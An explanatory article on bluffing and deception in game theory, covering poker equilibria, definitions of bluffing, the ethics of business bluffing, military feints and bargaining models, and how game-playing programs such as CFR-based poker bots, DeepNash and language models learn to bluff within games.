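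If Alice bluffs with one losing hand in three, she gains nothing against an opponent who knows it. She loses 50 cents a hand, the same as if she never bluffed. If Bob thinks she never bluffs and folds to every bet, she breaks even, but that 50-cent improvement depends entirely on his mistake. A $2 bet with a losing hand can therefore be part of a bluffing strategy or a concealed deception, and an observer can't tell which from a single hand.

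The test also does not depend on whether a statement is true. Mahon's survey includes an old joke about two travellers on a train from Moscow. Trofim asks Pavel where he is going, and Pavel truthfully answers "Pinsk". Trofim accuses him of naming his real destination to make Trofim think he is going to Minsk. If Pavel was relying on Trofim's distrust to mislead him, the trick contained no lie, but it would fail if Trofim knew that Pavel always names his true destination. It would therefore be a concealed deception made entirely of true statements. If Pavel instead named one of the two towns at random and Trofim knew this, Trofim would ignore the answer and Pavel would gain nothing by speaking.

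Alice's bet does better than Pavel's answer because Bob risks losing money if he ignores it. Two-thirds of her bets come from winning hands, and he pays $2 each time he calls one.

An equilibrium bluff doesn't give the opponent a wrong idea of the strategy or a probability that doesn't match the facts of the game, so it isn't a deception in that sense, but it is one if deception means acting so that the opponent's beliefs about the hidden fact end up further from the truth than they need have been. If Alice had checked, Bob would have known what she held. People who call poker a game of deception usually have this second sense in mind, and they are right, but it doesn't follow that a bluffer has anything to fear from an opponent who knows her strategy.

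### Can a player bluff by a fixed rule?

Sobel says that bluffs do not occur in two-player zero-sum games with a pure-strategy equilibrium, and that a sender who mixes is bluffing except in unusual cases. Von Neumann's model looks like a counterexample to the first claim. With $1 antes and a $2 bet, Alice plays a pure strategy of betting every hand below 1/9 and every hand above 7/9, yet writers on the model call the low bets bluffs.

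Bluffs certainly involve pretense. If Bob could see that Alice held 0.05, he would call with any better hand, and the bet would cost her an extra $2 nineteen times in twenty.

Whether the low bets are deceptive depends on a clause in the definition that requires the alternative message to leave the truth possible. When Alice follows a fixed rule, she sends one message with each hand. She never checks a hand of 0.05, so a check would convince Bob that she holds something between 1/9 and 7/9, which rules out her actual hand. Taken literally, the definition does not count the check as an improvement on the bet, so the bet does not deceive and the low bets are not bluffs. The same reasoning covers any fixed rule under which the sender uses every message with at least one hand.

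The puzzle remains with a small deck, so it doesn't arise just because von Neumann's hands can be any number between 0 and 1, while Sobel assumes a finite number of possible facts. With seven cards, Alice can follow a fixed rule of betting the 1, the 6 and the 7 and checking the rest. If Bob holds the 4, a bet tells him there is a one-in-three chance that she has the 1, and a check tells him that she doesn't have it.

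How finely one describes the hidden fact matters more. Bob doesn't care whether Alice's hand is 0.05 or 0.06. Suppose the hidden fact is only whether her hand is weak, meaning below 5/9, the point at which he starts to call. Bob gives a weak hand a probability of 1/3 after a bet and 2/3 after a check. Now the check leaves the truth possible and makes it more likely, so the bet with 0.05 is deceptive and counts as a bluff. In this coarser description Alice also appears to be mixing, because she bets one weak hand in five and Bob can't see what determines which. Bellman and Blackwell's point that the random deal can replace a player's own randomising applies to the definition as well as to the strategy.

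Sobel himself suggests another remedy for cases where some possibilities lie closer together than others, which is to measure how far the receiver's beliefs are from the truth on average. If Alice has a hand of 0.05, Bob's beliefs are off by an average of 0.57 after a bet and 0.39 after a check, because he thinks a strong hand is likely after a bet but expects a middling one after a check. Her bet is therefore deceptive on this measure too.

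A pure-strategy bluff is also possible without changing how the hands are described. If Alice has a winning hand three times in four in Basic Endgame, she bets every hand and Bob always folds. She never checks, so her play doesn't determine what Bob would conclude from a check. It is natural to assume he would take it as a sign of a losing hand, because betting a winner never earns her less than checking it. Her bet with a losing hand is then deceptive, and it is a charade because Bob would call if he could see the hand. It meets Sobel's definition of a bluff in a finite zero-sum game whose equilibrium is in pure strategies. Sobel accepts this sort of deception elsewhere in the same paper, where a job applicant could reveal her high ability but finds it not worthwhile and behaves like everyone else. His remark about pure strategies holds only if Bob would draw no conclusion from a check.

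The remark about mixing also needs care, because its wording changed between versions. In the working paper, a mixed strategy is a bluff if the receiver would change his behaviour on learning its realization, and if his choice affects the sender's payoff. In *Lying and deception in games*, the version that the Journal of Political Economy published in 2020, the first condition is that he would change his behaviour if he knew the sender's strategy. Taken literally, this would exclude the standard poker bluff, because Bob is already playing a best response to Alice's strategy and learning it would not change his play. He would change his play only if he learned which hand Alice held when she made this particular bet, which is much closer to the earlier wording.

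### Does knowing the rules make bluffing acceptable?

A bluff may be wrong even if it still works when the opponent knows the player's strategy. Moral philosophers have argued over whether bluffing is excused when everyone knows the rules. Hardly anyone objects to it in poker, so the dispute is about how far that excuse extends beyond the game.

Albert Carr defended bluffing in business by comparing it closely to poker in “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”, published in the Harvard Business Review in 1968. He argued that ordinary business practice breaks the rules of everyday morality, that many business people accept this, and that a firm which refuses to go along puts itself at a serious disadvantage. He concluded that the practices are legitimate. In the extracts in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, he regards most bluffing in business "simply as game strategy" and describes the ethics of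 business as "game ethics, different from the ethics of religion".

The comparison is weakened by the fact that a poker player bluffs with a bet, while a business person usually bluffs with a statement. Sherwood, in *A lie is a lie*, describes a salesman, Zach, who knowingly gives a customer the false impression that other buyers are interested and that his boss opposes a discount. Sherwood notes that many people regard this as normal negotiating, and that even those who condemn it tend to find it less bad than lies told elsewhere, but insists that it is still lying. In Sobel's terms, Zach's claims are lies because they have an accepted meaning and he believes them to be false. If the words do not directly affect his payoff, they are not bluffs, since a customer who knew the facts would make the same deal whatever Zach said.

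Poker players seem to think that agreeing to a game with bluffing does not mean agreeing to every kind of lie. The Philosophers' Magazine article *honour among thieves* describes how a player known as Mountain Mike tried to attack another, The-G, and had to be wrestled to the ground. The-G had lied to him but had broken no formal rule of the game. The article accepts that deception is an integral part of poker but still judges the lie to be out of bounds.

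The philosopher Thomas Carson defends negotiators differently, by denying that they lie. On one of his definitions, described in Mahon's survey, a person lies only when speaking in a context where the speaker roughly guarantees that what is said is true. Carson imagines two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate their positions. Each knows that the other does this, and knows that the other knows. When one of them names a false minimum price, he guarantees nothing and so does not lie. Carson also holds that misstating one's position is usually permissible when the other side is doing the same.

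Carson criticised a rival definition of lying because it implied that a notoriously dishonest person can't lie to people who he knows distrust him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carson's own definition appears to have the same consequence, since a speaker whom nobody trusts can hardly guarantee anything. The philosopher Roy Sorensen, by contrast, counts some false statements in negotiation as bald-faced lies, which are still lies although they fool nobody.

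An older version of the argument is based on consent. Hugo Grotius, whose view Mahon also reports, held that one cannot lie to someone who has expressly agreed to hear untruths, because that person has given up the right that a lie would violate. Poker players come close to giving such consent when they sit down to play, whereas a customer who walks into a shop does not.

Mérő (1998), in *Moral Calculations*, goes further than Carr, using game theory and Kantian ethics to argue that bluffing is permissible in everyday life. Kant's test is whether one could want everyone to act on the same rule. A lying promise fails this test because nobody would believe promises if everyone made them falsely. A bluffing strategy that passes the known-strategy test seems to do better, because it works even when everybody knows about it.

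James McBain makes two objections in his reply to Mérő, *The Moral Poker Face*. The first is that Mérő's argument depends on the players knowing that bluffing is part of the game, and people in everyday situations often lack that knowledge. The second is that even among people who have it, the strategies Mérő recommends do not guarantee an equilibrium.

McBain's point about knowledge is stronger than the one about equilibrium. The known-strategy test depends only on what would happen if the opponent knew the strategy, so a bluff can pass it even when the actual opponent has no idea that anyone might be bluffing. Every finite game has at least one equilibrium, but people who choose their own bluffing rates may never reach one, and outside two-player zero-sum games an equilibrium strategy may not protect anyone even if they do.

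How much an opponent's ignorance costs him depends on whether the bluffer exploits it. Suppose Bob is a beginner who thinks that nobody bluffs, so he folds to every bet. If Alice bluffs with one losing hand in six, he wins 25 cents a hand on average, the same as if he knew her strategy. By Kartik and colleagues' definition she has deceived him, since his belief about her bets is wrong, but the error costs him nothing. If she notices that he always folds and exploits this by bluffing with every losing hand, he loses $1 a hand on average. An informed opponent would win $1.50, so Bob's ignorance now costs him $2.50 a hand.

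Zach's conduct is closer to this second case. If his customer knew that he tells everyone about other buyers and a stubborn boss, the claims would not help Zach. A negotiator's "final offer," by contrast, can influence even a buyer who knows that some sellers are bluffing, because other sellers mean it and a buyer who refuses may lose the deal.

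## Bluffs and deceptions in war and bargaining

Poker players all see the same bets, but commanders in war see each other's moves imperfectly, through scouts and intercepted messages, and people who are bargaining can make claims without penalty. Economists and political scientists have modelled several tactics that exploit these conditions. Some, like a well-judged poker bluff, still work when the opponent knows the strategy, while others are concealed deceptions.

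### Attacking on two fronts

A feint is a military move meant to mislead the enemy about where the main attack will come. In *Feints*, Hendricks and McAfee (2006) model an attacker who divides her forces between two fronts. Only she knows which front matters more to her. The defender gets an intelligence report that indicates one of the fronts, then divides his own forces. The more of her force she sends to a front, the more likely the report is to indicate it, and the report is certain to do so if she sends everything there.

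Suppose that the two armies are the same size and that only one front matters, with each front equally likely to be the one. The attacker wants to outnumber the defender there by as much as possible. As a made-up example of poor intelligence, let the chance that the report indicates a front be 1/2 + 4(*x* − 1/2)³, where *x* is the share of the attacker's force at that front. A front with three-quarters of her force is then indicated in only 56% of reports.

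If the attacker sends her whole army to the real target, the defender always finds out and meets her there with his whole army, so she has no advantage. She does best to send 79% of her army to the real target and 21% to the other front. The report is then right just under 60% of the time. The defender should still send his whole army to the front it indicates, because it is right more often than not. She has 79% of an army at the target and he has an average of about 60%, so the feint gains her an advantage of about 19% of an army.

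The attacker divides her forces in the same proportions every time, and the defender knows those proportions. She doesn't need to randomise, because he doesn't know which front is the real target and his reports are too poor for him to work it out.

If the reports almost always indicate the front with the larger force, a small feint won't fool the defender, and the attacker has to mix her strategies. If she always sent slightly more than half her army to the decoy, the defender would learn to go to the front that the report did not indicate. In equilibrium, she sometimes sends her whole army to the real target and sometimes just under half. He puts three-quarters of his army at the front the report indicates and a quarter at the other. An all-out attack then pits a whole army against three-quarters of one, and a sneak attack pits half an army against a quarter, so her advantage is a quarter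 of an army either way.

If the defender cares only about how much of his force is in the right place on average, the attacker feints half the time. He then learns nothing from the report about which front is the real target, but he still can't ignore it. If he split his army evenly every time, she could attack all-out and have an advantage of half an army. Like Bob when he faces a bet, he is indifferent between his options but has to choose them in the right proportions.

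Better intelligence doesn't always help him:

| What the report is like | What the attacker sends to the real target | Her average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Close to a coin toss unless she sends everyone to one front | Nearly everyone | 50% of an army |
| Poor, as in the formula above | 79% | 19% |
| Indicates a front with a chance equal to her share of force there | Many divisions are equally good | 0 |
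| Almost always indicates the larger force | Everyone or just under half, at random | 25% |

Hendricks and McAfee find that the attacker can use a fixed division of her army only when the report is less revealing than in the third row. When it is more revealing, she has to mix. Further improvements in the report then help her by making a false report easier to produce, since she needs to send only a little over half her army to the decoy.

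Before invading Normandy in 1944, the Allies tried to keep the German army near Calais. They invented an army group under General George Patton, placed plywood aircraft and inflatable tanks near Dover, and sent coded radio messages for the Germans to intercept. Even after the landings began, they dropped two bombs on Calais for every one on Normandy, and nineteen German divisions stayed at Calais.

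Hendricks and McAfee class the Allied deception over Normandy as a feint against poor intelligence. But the defender in their model always allows for the possibility that he is looking at a decoy, whereas the German commanders believed that Normandy was the diversion. If they had known how readily the Allies would invent an army, they might have trusted the evidence less. The operation may therefore have been partly a concealed deception. Its success doesn't show which kind of tactic it was, because either kind can succeed once.

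### Standing firm when outnumbered

Two Chinese legends describe bluffs closer to those in poker. Li Guang, with 100 horsemen, and Zhuge Liang, in an almost undefended city, each met a much stronger army. Instead of retreating, each ordered his men to act as if they were luring the enemy into an ambush, and the enemy withdrew. Cotton and Liu (2011) model both stories in *100 Horsemen and the empty city* as a game in which the general knows whether he has troops in hiding, but the enemy knows only how likely that is.

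Suppose a weak general loses 1 if he flees, 4 if he stands and the enemy attacks, and nothing if he stands and the enemy leaves. Strong generals always stand. The enemy gains 3 by attacking a weak general who stands, and loses 6 by attacking a strong one, whose troops are waiting in ambush. The enemy therefore breaks even on average by attacking when two-thirds of the generals who stand are weak.

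If four generals in five are weak, the equilibrium is mixed. Weak generals stand half the time, and the enemy attacks one time in four. If only half of all generals are weak, every weak general stands and the enemy always leaves. The enemy knows that half the generals who stand are bluffing, but attacking would still leave him 1.5 worse off on average. The same thing happens in Basic Endgame when Alice has so many winning hands that she can always bet and Bob always folds.

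A commander famous for ambushes can bluff more freely than an unknown one. The bluff can work even if the enemy understands the strategy perfectly, as long as he can't count the troops. Legends about such bluffs are poor evidence of how often they succeed, since people are more likely to retell the ones that did.

### Hiding an army

A strong side may also want to look weak. In the autumn of 1950, as UN forces under the American general Douglas MacArthur advanced through North Korea, China secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into Korea to stop them. The soldiers hid under camouflage by day, and their officers could shoot anyone who broke cover when aircraft appeared. In late November MacArthur's command estimated that no more than about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced over 440,000 UN troops. When MacArthur launched what he hoped would be his final offensive, the Chinese forces defeated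 it.

The strategist Thomas Schelling found this secrecy hard to explain, because an open show of force might have stopped the advance without a fight. In *Feigning Weakness*, Slantchev (2010) explains it by a strong state's conflicting aims in a crisis. The state needs its opponent to believe it is strong to get a good settlement, but if war comes anyway, it does better against an enemy who thought it was weak and did not prepare.

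In Slantchev's model, a state that privately knows whether it is strong or weak demands a share of some prize. Its opponent either accepts or fights, and can pay for extra preparations before fighting. Suppose the prize is worth 100, a war costs each side 5, preparing costs the opponent another 15, and the state is equally likely to be strong or weak. Its chances of winning a war are:

| | Opponent unprepared | Opponent prepared |
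|---|---|---|
| Strong state | 90% | 60% |
| Weak state | 10% | 0% |

Preparing is worth 30 to the opponent against a strong state and 10 against a weak one. The opponent is therefore better off preparing only if the chance that the state is strong is above one in four.

The model has several equilibria. In one, a weak state always demands 35. A strong state demands 80 two-thirds of the time and otherwise demands 35, as if it were weak. The opponent rejects a demand for 80 four times in five, and prepares for war when he does. He rejects a demand for 35 half the time, and then goes to war unprepared because only a quarter of the states that demand 35 are strong.

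A strong state averages 60 whether it demands 80 or 35. If it demands 80, it gets 80 when the opponent accepts and an average of 55 from a war against a prepared enemy. If it demands 35, it gets only 35 when the opponent accepts but an average of 85 from a war in which it surprises him, so it would much rather he refused.

This tactic works even though the opponent knows how often strong states use it. If strong states never asked for 35, the opponent would know that any state making a modest demand was weak and would concede no more than 15. Weak states would then get 15 instead of an average of 20, while strong states could average at most about 61 instead of 60. A state that did not yet know whether it would be strong or weak would expect 40 with the feigning and at most about 38 without it. Weak states benefit from the feigning, although strong states do it. In poker, by contrast, Alice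 bluffs with her losing hands and profits on her winning ones.

One might expect strong states to hide their strength more often when surprise is worth more. The model implies the opposite. If a strong state's chance of beating an unprepared enemy rises from 90% to 95%, it feigns weakness one time in four instead of one in three. The opponent now has more to lose by being unprepared, so it takes less suspicion to make him prepare. Strong states also pretend less often when strength is more common. If three states in four are strong, each of them feigns weakness only one time in nine. (One sentence in Slantchev's article has this relationship the wrong way round, but his formula is clear.)

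Slantchev's account of Korea depends on the assumption that China would have preferred to deter the Americans without a war. Some scholars think China's leaders were eager to fight, in which case it is not puzzling that they hid their troops.

### Bids that cost money even when they work

A poker player who bluffs successfully gets her bet back along with the pot. In many other contests, people can't recover what they spend on looking strong. Lobbyists, litigants and companies racing to develop the same product pay their expenses whether they win or lose.

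In *Costly Signalling in Auctions*, Hörner and Sahuguet (2007) study an auction in which two people bid for an item and each knows only what it is worth to himself. The first bidder opens with either a low bid or a high one, called a jump bid. After a jump bid, the second bidder must match it or quit. If he matches it, or if the opening bid was low, both make a final sealed bid. In the version that Hörner and Sahuguet solve most generally, both bidders, including the loser, pay everything they have bid.

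They find that bidders who put a low value on the item open low, while those with a middling value bluff by making a jump bid, then give up if the other bidder matches it. Bidders with a high value choose at random between a jump bid and a low one.

The weakest bidders do not bluff because even a successful bluff costs money. Suppose a jump bid costs 10 and makes the other bidder quit half the time. A bluffer who values the item at 40 wins 20 in value on average for his 10, but one who values it at 15 wins only 7.5 and so loses money. In von Neumann's poker game, players with the worst hands can bluff because the pot is worth the same whatever they hold.

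A poker player with a strong hand wants his opponent to put more money in, but a keen bidder wants his rival to bid less, which gives him a reason to open low. A jump bid may drive the rival out, but a rival who stays expects strong competition and makes a higher final bid. A low opening suggests weakness, so the rival may not bother to bid much. If keen bidders always made jump bids, a low opening would prove that a bidder was not keen, and the rival would bid very little against it. A keen bidder could then open low and win at a low price. To prevent this, some low openings have to come from keen bidders.

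The second bidder knows all this, but he still quits after a jump bid if the item isn't worth enough to him, because he can't tell a bluffer from a keen bidder who will make the final round expensive. Hörner and Sahuguet find that the first bidder earns strictly more with these signals than without them.

### Lies that need a believer

All these tactics require a player to give up or risk something. A lie about one's intentions need not do either, and it is much less reliable. Suppose an attacker announces which of two equally valuable fronts she will attack, and then attacks either that front or the other. The defender can guard only one, and the attack succeeds if he guards the wrong one. With no announcement, each side would choose at random and half of all attacks would succeed. The announcement doesn't change this if both players reason correctly, because she gains only what he loses,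 and she would have a reason to lie if he had any reason to believe her.

In 2003 the economist Vincent Crawford published a model, prompted by Hendricks and McAfee's work on feints, in which some players follow a mechanical rule, such as believing what they hear, instead of reasoning this way. Suppose that 60% of defenders are credulous. An attacker who always lies succeeds against all of them. The other 40% work out that she is lying and stop every attack, so her success rate is 60%.

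If only 40% are credulous, always lying would succeed 40% of the time, which is worse than choosing at random. She has to tell the truth half the time, and her success rate falls back to 50%. Ettinger and Jehiel (2005) explain in *Towards a Theory of Deception* that Crawford's general result has the same form. Rational players can exploit mechanical players only when enough players are mechanical. Otherwise, everyone gets the value of the game.

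Crawford also found that a fully rational player can sometimes fool another. Suppose that three attackers in four always tell the truth about which front they will attack, and the fourth always lies. A defender who can't tell them apart should believe every announcement. He then stops three-quarters of all attacks, more than the half he could guarantee by choosing a front at random, but the liar always gets through. The lie works only because he doesn't know which attacker he is facing. If he knew she was the liar, he would guard the other front and stop her.

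### Misreading the first move

A player can also be deceived even if he keeps accurate records and updates his beliefs by the rules of probability. In *A Theory of Deception*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2010) show how this can happen when he knows how often each kind of opponent takes an action overall, but not how that frequency depends on the situation.

Their example is a zero-sum game that the same two players play twice. Each round, she chooses top or bottom while he chooses left or right, and he pays her:

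| | He plays left | He plays right |
|---|---|---|
| She plays top | 5 | 3 |
| She plays bottom | 0 | 7 |

In equilibrium she plays top seven times in nine and he plays left four times in nine. She then wins an average of 35/9 a round, or about 7.8 over the two rounds.

Suppose two kinds of player are equally common in her position. A deceiver plays top in the first round and bottom in the second. A simpler player plays top both times, because she knows only that he plays left half the time overall, and top looks better against that average. He knows that simpler players always play top and that deceivers play it half the time, but he doesn't know that deceivers always play top in the first round.

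His reasoning then goes as follows:

1. Before the first round, he thinks she will play top with probability 3/4. Playing left would cost him 3.75 on average and playing right would cost him 4, so he plays left. She plays top and wins 5.
2. Having seen top, he revises his estimate of whom he is facing. He thinks a simpler player was certain to play it and a deceiver had only an even chance, so he puts the probability of a simpler player at 2/3.
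3. He therefore expects top again with probability 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or 5/6. Left would now cost him about 4.2 on average and right about 3.7, so he plays right.
4. A deceiver plays bottom and wins 7, for a total of 12. A simpler player plays top and wins 3, for a total of 8.

He loses 10 on average. His mistake is in the second step. Both kinds of player open with top, so he learns nothing from seeing it, and the chance that he is facing a deceiver is still one half. In the second round, he would lose 2.5 on average by playing left, but he loses 5 by playing right.

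If he understood the deceiver's strategy, he would play right in the first round and left in the second. She would win 3 and then nothing, as Ettinger and Jehiel point out in the earlier paper. She would soon have to give up the tactic, and could expect only the equilibrium average of 7.8 against an opponent who reasons correctly. The deception therefore fails the known-strategy test. It is also a gamble, because it earns her 12 if he misreads her and 3 if he doesn't. It beats playing safe only if she is more than 53% sure that he will misread her.

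He could hold any opponent to an average of 7.8 by playing his equilibrium mixture in both rounds. He doesn't, because he calculates from his records that he should lose only about 7.1 by playing differently. He actually does worse on average than the value of the game, which never happens to a reasoning player in Crawford's model, though such a player may be fooled on occasion.

Ettinger and Jehiel connect his mistake to what psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what people do by their character and overlook their situation. In one experiment, Stanford students set each other quiz questions. Those who answered rated themselves below those who asked, even though they knew the questioners could choose any questions they liked.

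The error is easy to correct, which limits how long the deception can last. Anyone who kept separate records for the two rounds would see that deceivers never play top in the second. In Ettinger and Jehiel's learning process, each person plays one match and then leaves, and newcomers with this coarse knowledge see only the pooled figures. People who meet the same opponents repeatedly have a better chance of noticing the pattern.

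Some evidence suggests that people do reason coarsely. Ettinger and Jehiel (2021), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, tested a tactic in which a hostile sender tells the truth until the period that matters most and then lies. Hostile senders used it about a quarter of the time, and it earned more than any other strategy the researchers observed. Most receivers who had not yet caught the sender in a lie were not cautious in the crucial period. The results fit a model in which three-quarters of the participants reasoned coarsely.

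### When both sides can lose

War and bargaining are rarely zero-sum, so a bluff or deception can also change how much there is to share. In the numerical example of feigned weakness, 60% of crises end in war. If strong states always revealed their strength, the figure could be as low as 38%. The opponent rejects half of the modest demands because most come from weak states, but some of the resulting wars are against strong states. These extra wars cost less because the opponent has not paid to prepare for them. A bluff can also save resources. When a jump bid persuades a rival to quit, neither bidder has to pay for a final round.

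Bargaining also differs in that the listener may have good reason to believe what he hears. A defender who hears an announcement about the next attack can ignore it and guard a front at random, which holds the attacker's success rate to 50%. A buyer who ignores everything sellers tell him may lose a house he wanted because a seller's claim about another buyer was true. Honest sellers want him to believe them, and he often benefits from doing so, which gives a dishonest seller the chance to deceive him.

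Ettinger and Jehiel apply their theory to the sale of a house. Mrs A asks a high price. She mentions a small fault in the heating and lowers the price slightly, then says that another buyer is interested and that she can't go any lower. Mr B can't check either claim in time. The admission about the heating makes her seem honest, so he believes her about the other buyer and pays.

Suppose that half of all sellers are honest and that 40% of houses have a small fault, which honest sellers always mention. Opportunists mention a fault, real or not, whenever they ask a high price, which they do in one sale out of five, and never otherwise. Over all sales, honest sellers mention a fault 40% of the time and opportunists 20%. If Mr B knows only these averages, he concludes that a seller who mentions a fault is honest with probability 2/3. But in high-priced sales every opportunist mentions a fault,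 so the correct probability is 2/7, and Mrs A's admission about the heating should make him trust her less.

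## Computing a bluffing strategy, and leaving it to exploit mistakes

A few equations are enough to solve a game with one bet. In full-size poker, though, a player can face trillions of situations, and the right bluffing rate in each depends on play in the others. The strongest poker programs find their strategies by playing against themselves and correcting their play. Most use some form of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a method that Martin Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007.

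### How bluffing emerges from regret

In CFR, the regret for an action is how much more a player would have earned by taking that action than by following her current strategy. After each round of play, the program adds each action's regret to a running total for that action. In the next round, it chooses among the actions in proportion to their totals, ignoring any that are negative. If no total is positive, it can keep its current strategy.

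This example returns to the one-bet game, with $1 antes, a $2 bet and a winning hand for Alice one time in four. In equilibrium, she bluffs with one losing hand in six and Bob calls half her bets. Programs usually start by choosing at random, but here Alice starts by never bluffing and Bob starts by folding to every bet, which makes it easier to see where the bluffs come from. Alice bets all her winning hands throughout, and each round uses average results to remove the effect of luck.

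In the first round, Alice checks her losing hands and loses $1 with each. A bet would have won $1, because Bob would have folded. Her regret for not betting is therefore $2, and in the next round she bets every losing hand. Bob has no regret, because folding to a winning hand cost him $1 and calling would have cost him $3.

In the second round Bob is still folding, but now Alice always bets. Over four typical deals, one with a winning hand and three with losing ones, he loses $4. If he had called, he would have won $3 three times and lost $3 once, for a gain of $6. His regret for calling is $10 in this round and −$2 from the first, so from the third round he calls every bet. Alice's totals for each losing hand then develop as follows:

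| Round | Losing hands Alice bets | Bets Bob calls | Total regret for betting | Total regret for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | $2.00 | $0 |
| 2 | All | None | $2.00 | −$2.00 |
| 3 | All | All | $2.00 | $0 |
| 4 | All | All | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| 5 | Half | All | $1.00 | $3.00 |
| 6 | A quarter | All | −$0.50 | $3.50 |

The procedure uses only the payoffs, with no instruction to mislead anyone. Alice starts to bluff because Bob folds too often, and bluffs less when he calls too often.

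In the seventh round she stops bluffing. Many rounds later Bob goes back to folding, and bluffs become profitable again. The players' current strategies keep swinging like this, but their averages over all rounds settle. On average, Alice bluffs with one losing hand in six and Bob calls half the time. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. A player's total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so the regret per round shrinks towards zero. If neither player could have earned more than an extra cent a round by sticking to a single plan, then neither could gain more than two cents a round by abandoning their average strategy while the other kept to theirs, so the two averages are close to an equilibrium.

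Most games involve more than one decision, so CFR keeps separate regret totals for each situation a player can tell apart. It weights each regret by how likely the cards and the opponent's choices were to lead to that situation, assuming the player was trying to reach it. This assumption is the "counterfactual" part, and it lets the program learn about plays it currently avoids.

### How far from equilibrium?

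In small games, a computer can find the best response to a strategy and so measure its exploitability exactly. *BluffJAX* (2026), which describes a set of games for testing learning programs, reports an exploitability of 0.458 for random play in Kuhn's three-card game. With a $1 ante, a perfect opponent would win about 46 cents a hand, averaged over the two seats. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that CFR brings exploitability in the same game below 0.01 within 930 rounds. A variant called CFR+ needs only 340 rounds. It resets negative totals to zero, so an action that once did badly can return sooner.

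The survey also tested fictitious play, an older method in which each player responds to the other's average strategy so far. This version got stuck at 0.33. It computed each response as if the opponent's possible cards were equally likely, whatever the opponent had done, so it ignored what a bet reveals about those cards.

In large games nobody can compute the best response to a program's strategy, so researchers usually report its results against particular opponents. Those results show how strong the program is against the opponents it has played, but another player might still find a way to beat it.

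### From limit hold'em to Stratego

Most of the research has used Texas hold'em, in which each player has two private cards and shares up to five face-up cards with the others. In the limit version, the rules fix the size of each bet. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues essentially solved this version for two players, which means even a perfect opponent could win almost nothing against their strategy.

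In no-limit hold'em, players choose how much to bet, which makes the game vastly larger than limit hold'em. In 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat top professionals at the two-player version. Libratus used over 15 million core-hours of computing (one core-hour is one processor core running for an hour), according to *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026). Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, reached a superhuman level at the six-player version in 2019. With that many players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose on average, so the evidence for Pluribus's strength comes from its results.

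CFR has to store a number for every action in every situation, which is impossible in Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. Perolat and colleagues instead trained their program, DeepNash, by penalizing each side for straying from a reference strategy, which damped the swings until play settled. The settled strategy then became the new reference, and the process repeated. In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong human players on the Gravon website, which put it third in the site's all-time ranking.

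DeepNash bluffed by making weak pieces look strong and strong pieces look weak. In one game it chased an opponent's 8 with a Scout, a weak piece, as though the Scout were the 10, the highest rank. The opponent attacked the Scout with the Spy, which can capture a 10, and lost the Spy. In another game, DeepNash moved its hidden 10 in a way that made it look weak, and the opponent attacked it with an 8 and lost the 8. Chasing an 8 with a Scout would be a mistake if the opponent knew the piece was a Scout, just as betting a losing hand would be if Bob could see Alice's card. Perolat and colleagues trained the program only to approach an equilibrium, and note that they use words like "deception" because a human observer naturally would.

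Ataraxos, a successor to DeepNash, has since overtaken it. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) report in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Its training cost a few thousand dollars, about 1/500th of the computing cost of the earlier effort. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew the program would not adapt to him, so the match tested exploitability in practice as well as strength, although one expert's failure to find a flaw does not prove there is none. During development, Sokota and colleagues found that if they too quickly relaxed the pressure to keep play varied, the program improved fast at first but then lost its randomness and often became easy to exploit.

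They used the same methods for Barrage Stratego, a faster version with eight pieces a side that calls for more bluffing. The program won all four of its 50-game series against three of the world's top four players.

Programs have also beaten the best humans at other games with hidden information. In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can reach. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports that the program Obscuro beat the top-ranked human by 16 games to 4. Generals.io is an online war game with a hidden map. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a program won 189 games and lost 67 against the player the game's community regards as the best ever.

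### Two learning methods that both bluff

Researchers seldom count how often a program bluffs. *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg, 2025) does this for two programs. One used CFR, and the other was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns from experience how much each action is likely to earn. They trained against each other for 100,000 hands of Leduc hold'em, a simplified game with one private card each and one shared card, then played another 100,000 for the analysis.

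By the simpler of two measures, a bluff was a raise with a card below a 10 and no pair, and it succeeded if the opponent folded at once. CFR bluffed more often, but the success rates were close:

| | CFR | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Successful bluffs, simple measure | 36% | 34% |
| Successful bluffs, stricter measure | 37% | 39% |

Začiragić and colleagues take this as a sign that bluffing comes from the game rather than the algorithm. Both programs bluffed, which supports this view, as does Alice's behaviour in the worked example. The success rates are weaker evidence because they depend on how often the other program folds. In the one-bet game with a pot-sized bet, half of Alice's bluffs succeed against Bob's equilibrium strategy, however often she bluffs.

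The experiment is also weak evidence about equilibrium bluffing rates. The CFR program trained against the DQN instead of against itself, and neither had settled by the end. The deck had 52 cards instead of the usual six, and a raise with a 9 counted as a bluff even though a 9 can win a showdown.

### Language models at the poker table

Language models learn mainly from text, which includes a lot of advice about bluffing. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) tested how well these models play two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that stays close to equilibrium. They measured results in big blinds (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand). For comparison, a strong professional wins about 5 big blinds per 100 hands against ordinary opponents.

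| Player | Big blinds lost per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31 |
| A program that always folds | 65 |
| GPT-4 | 136 |

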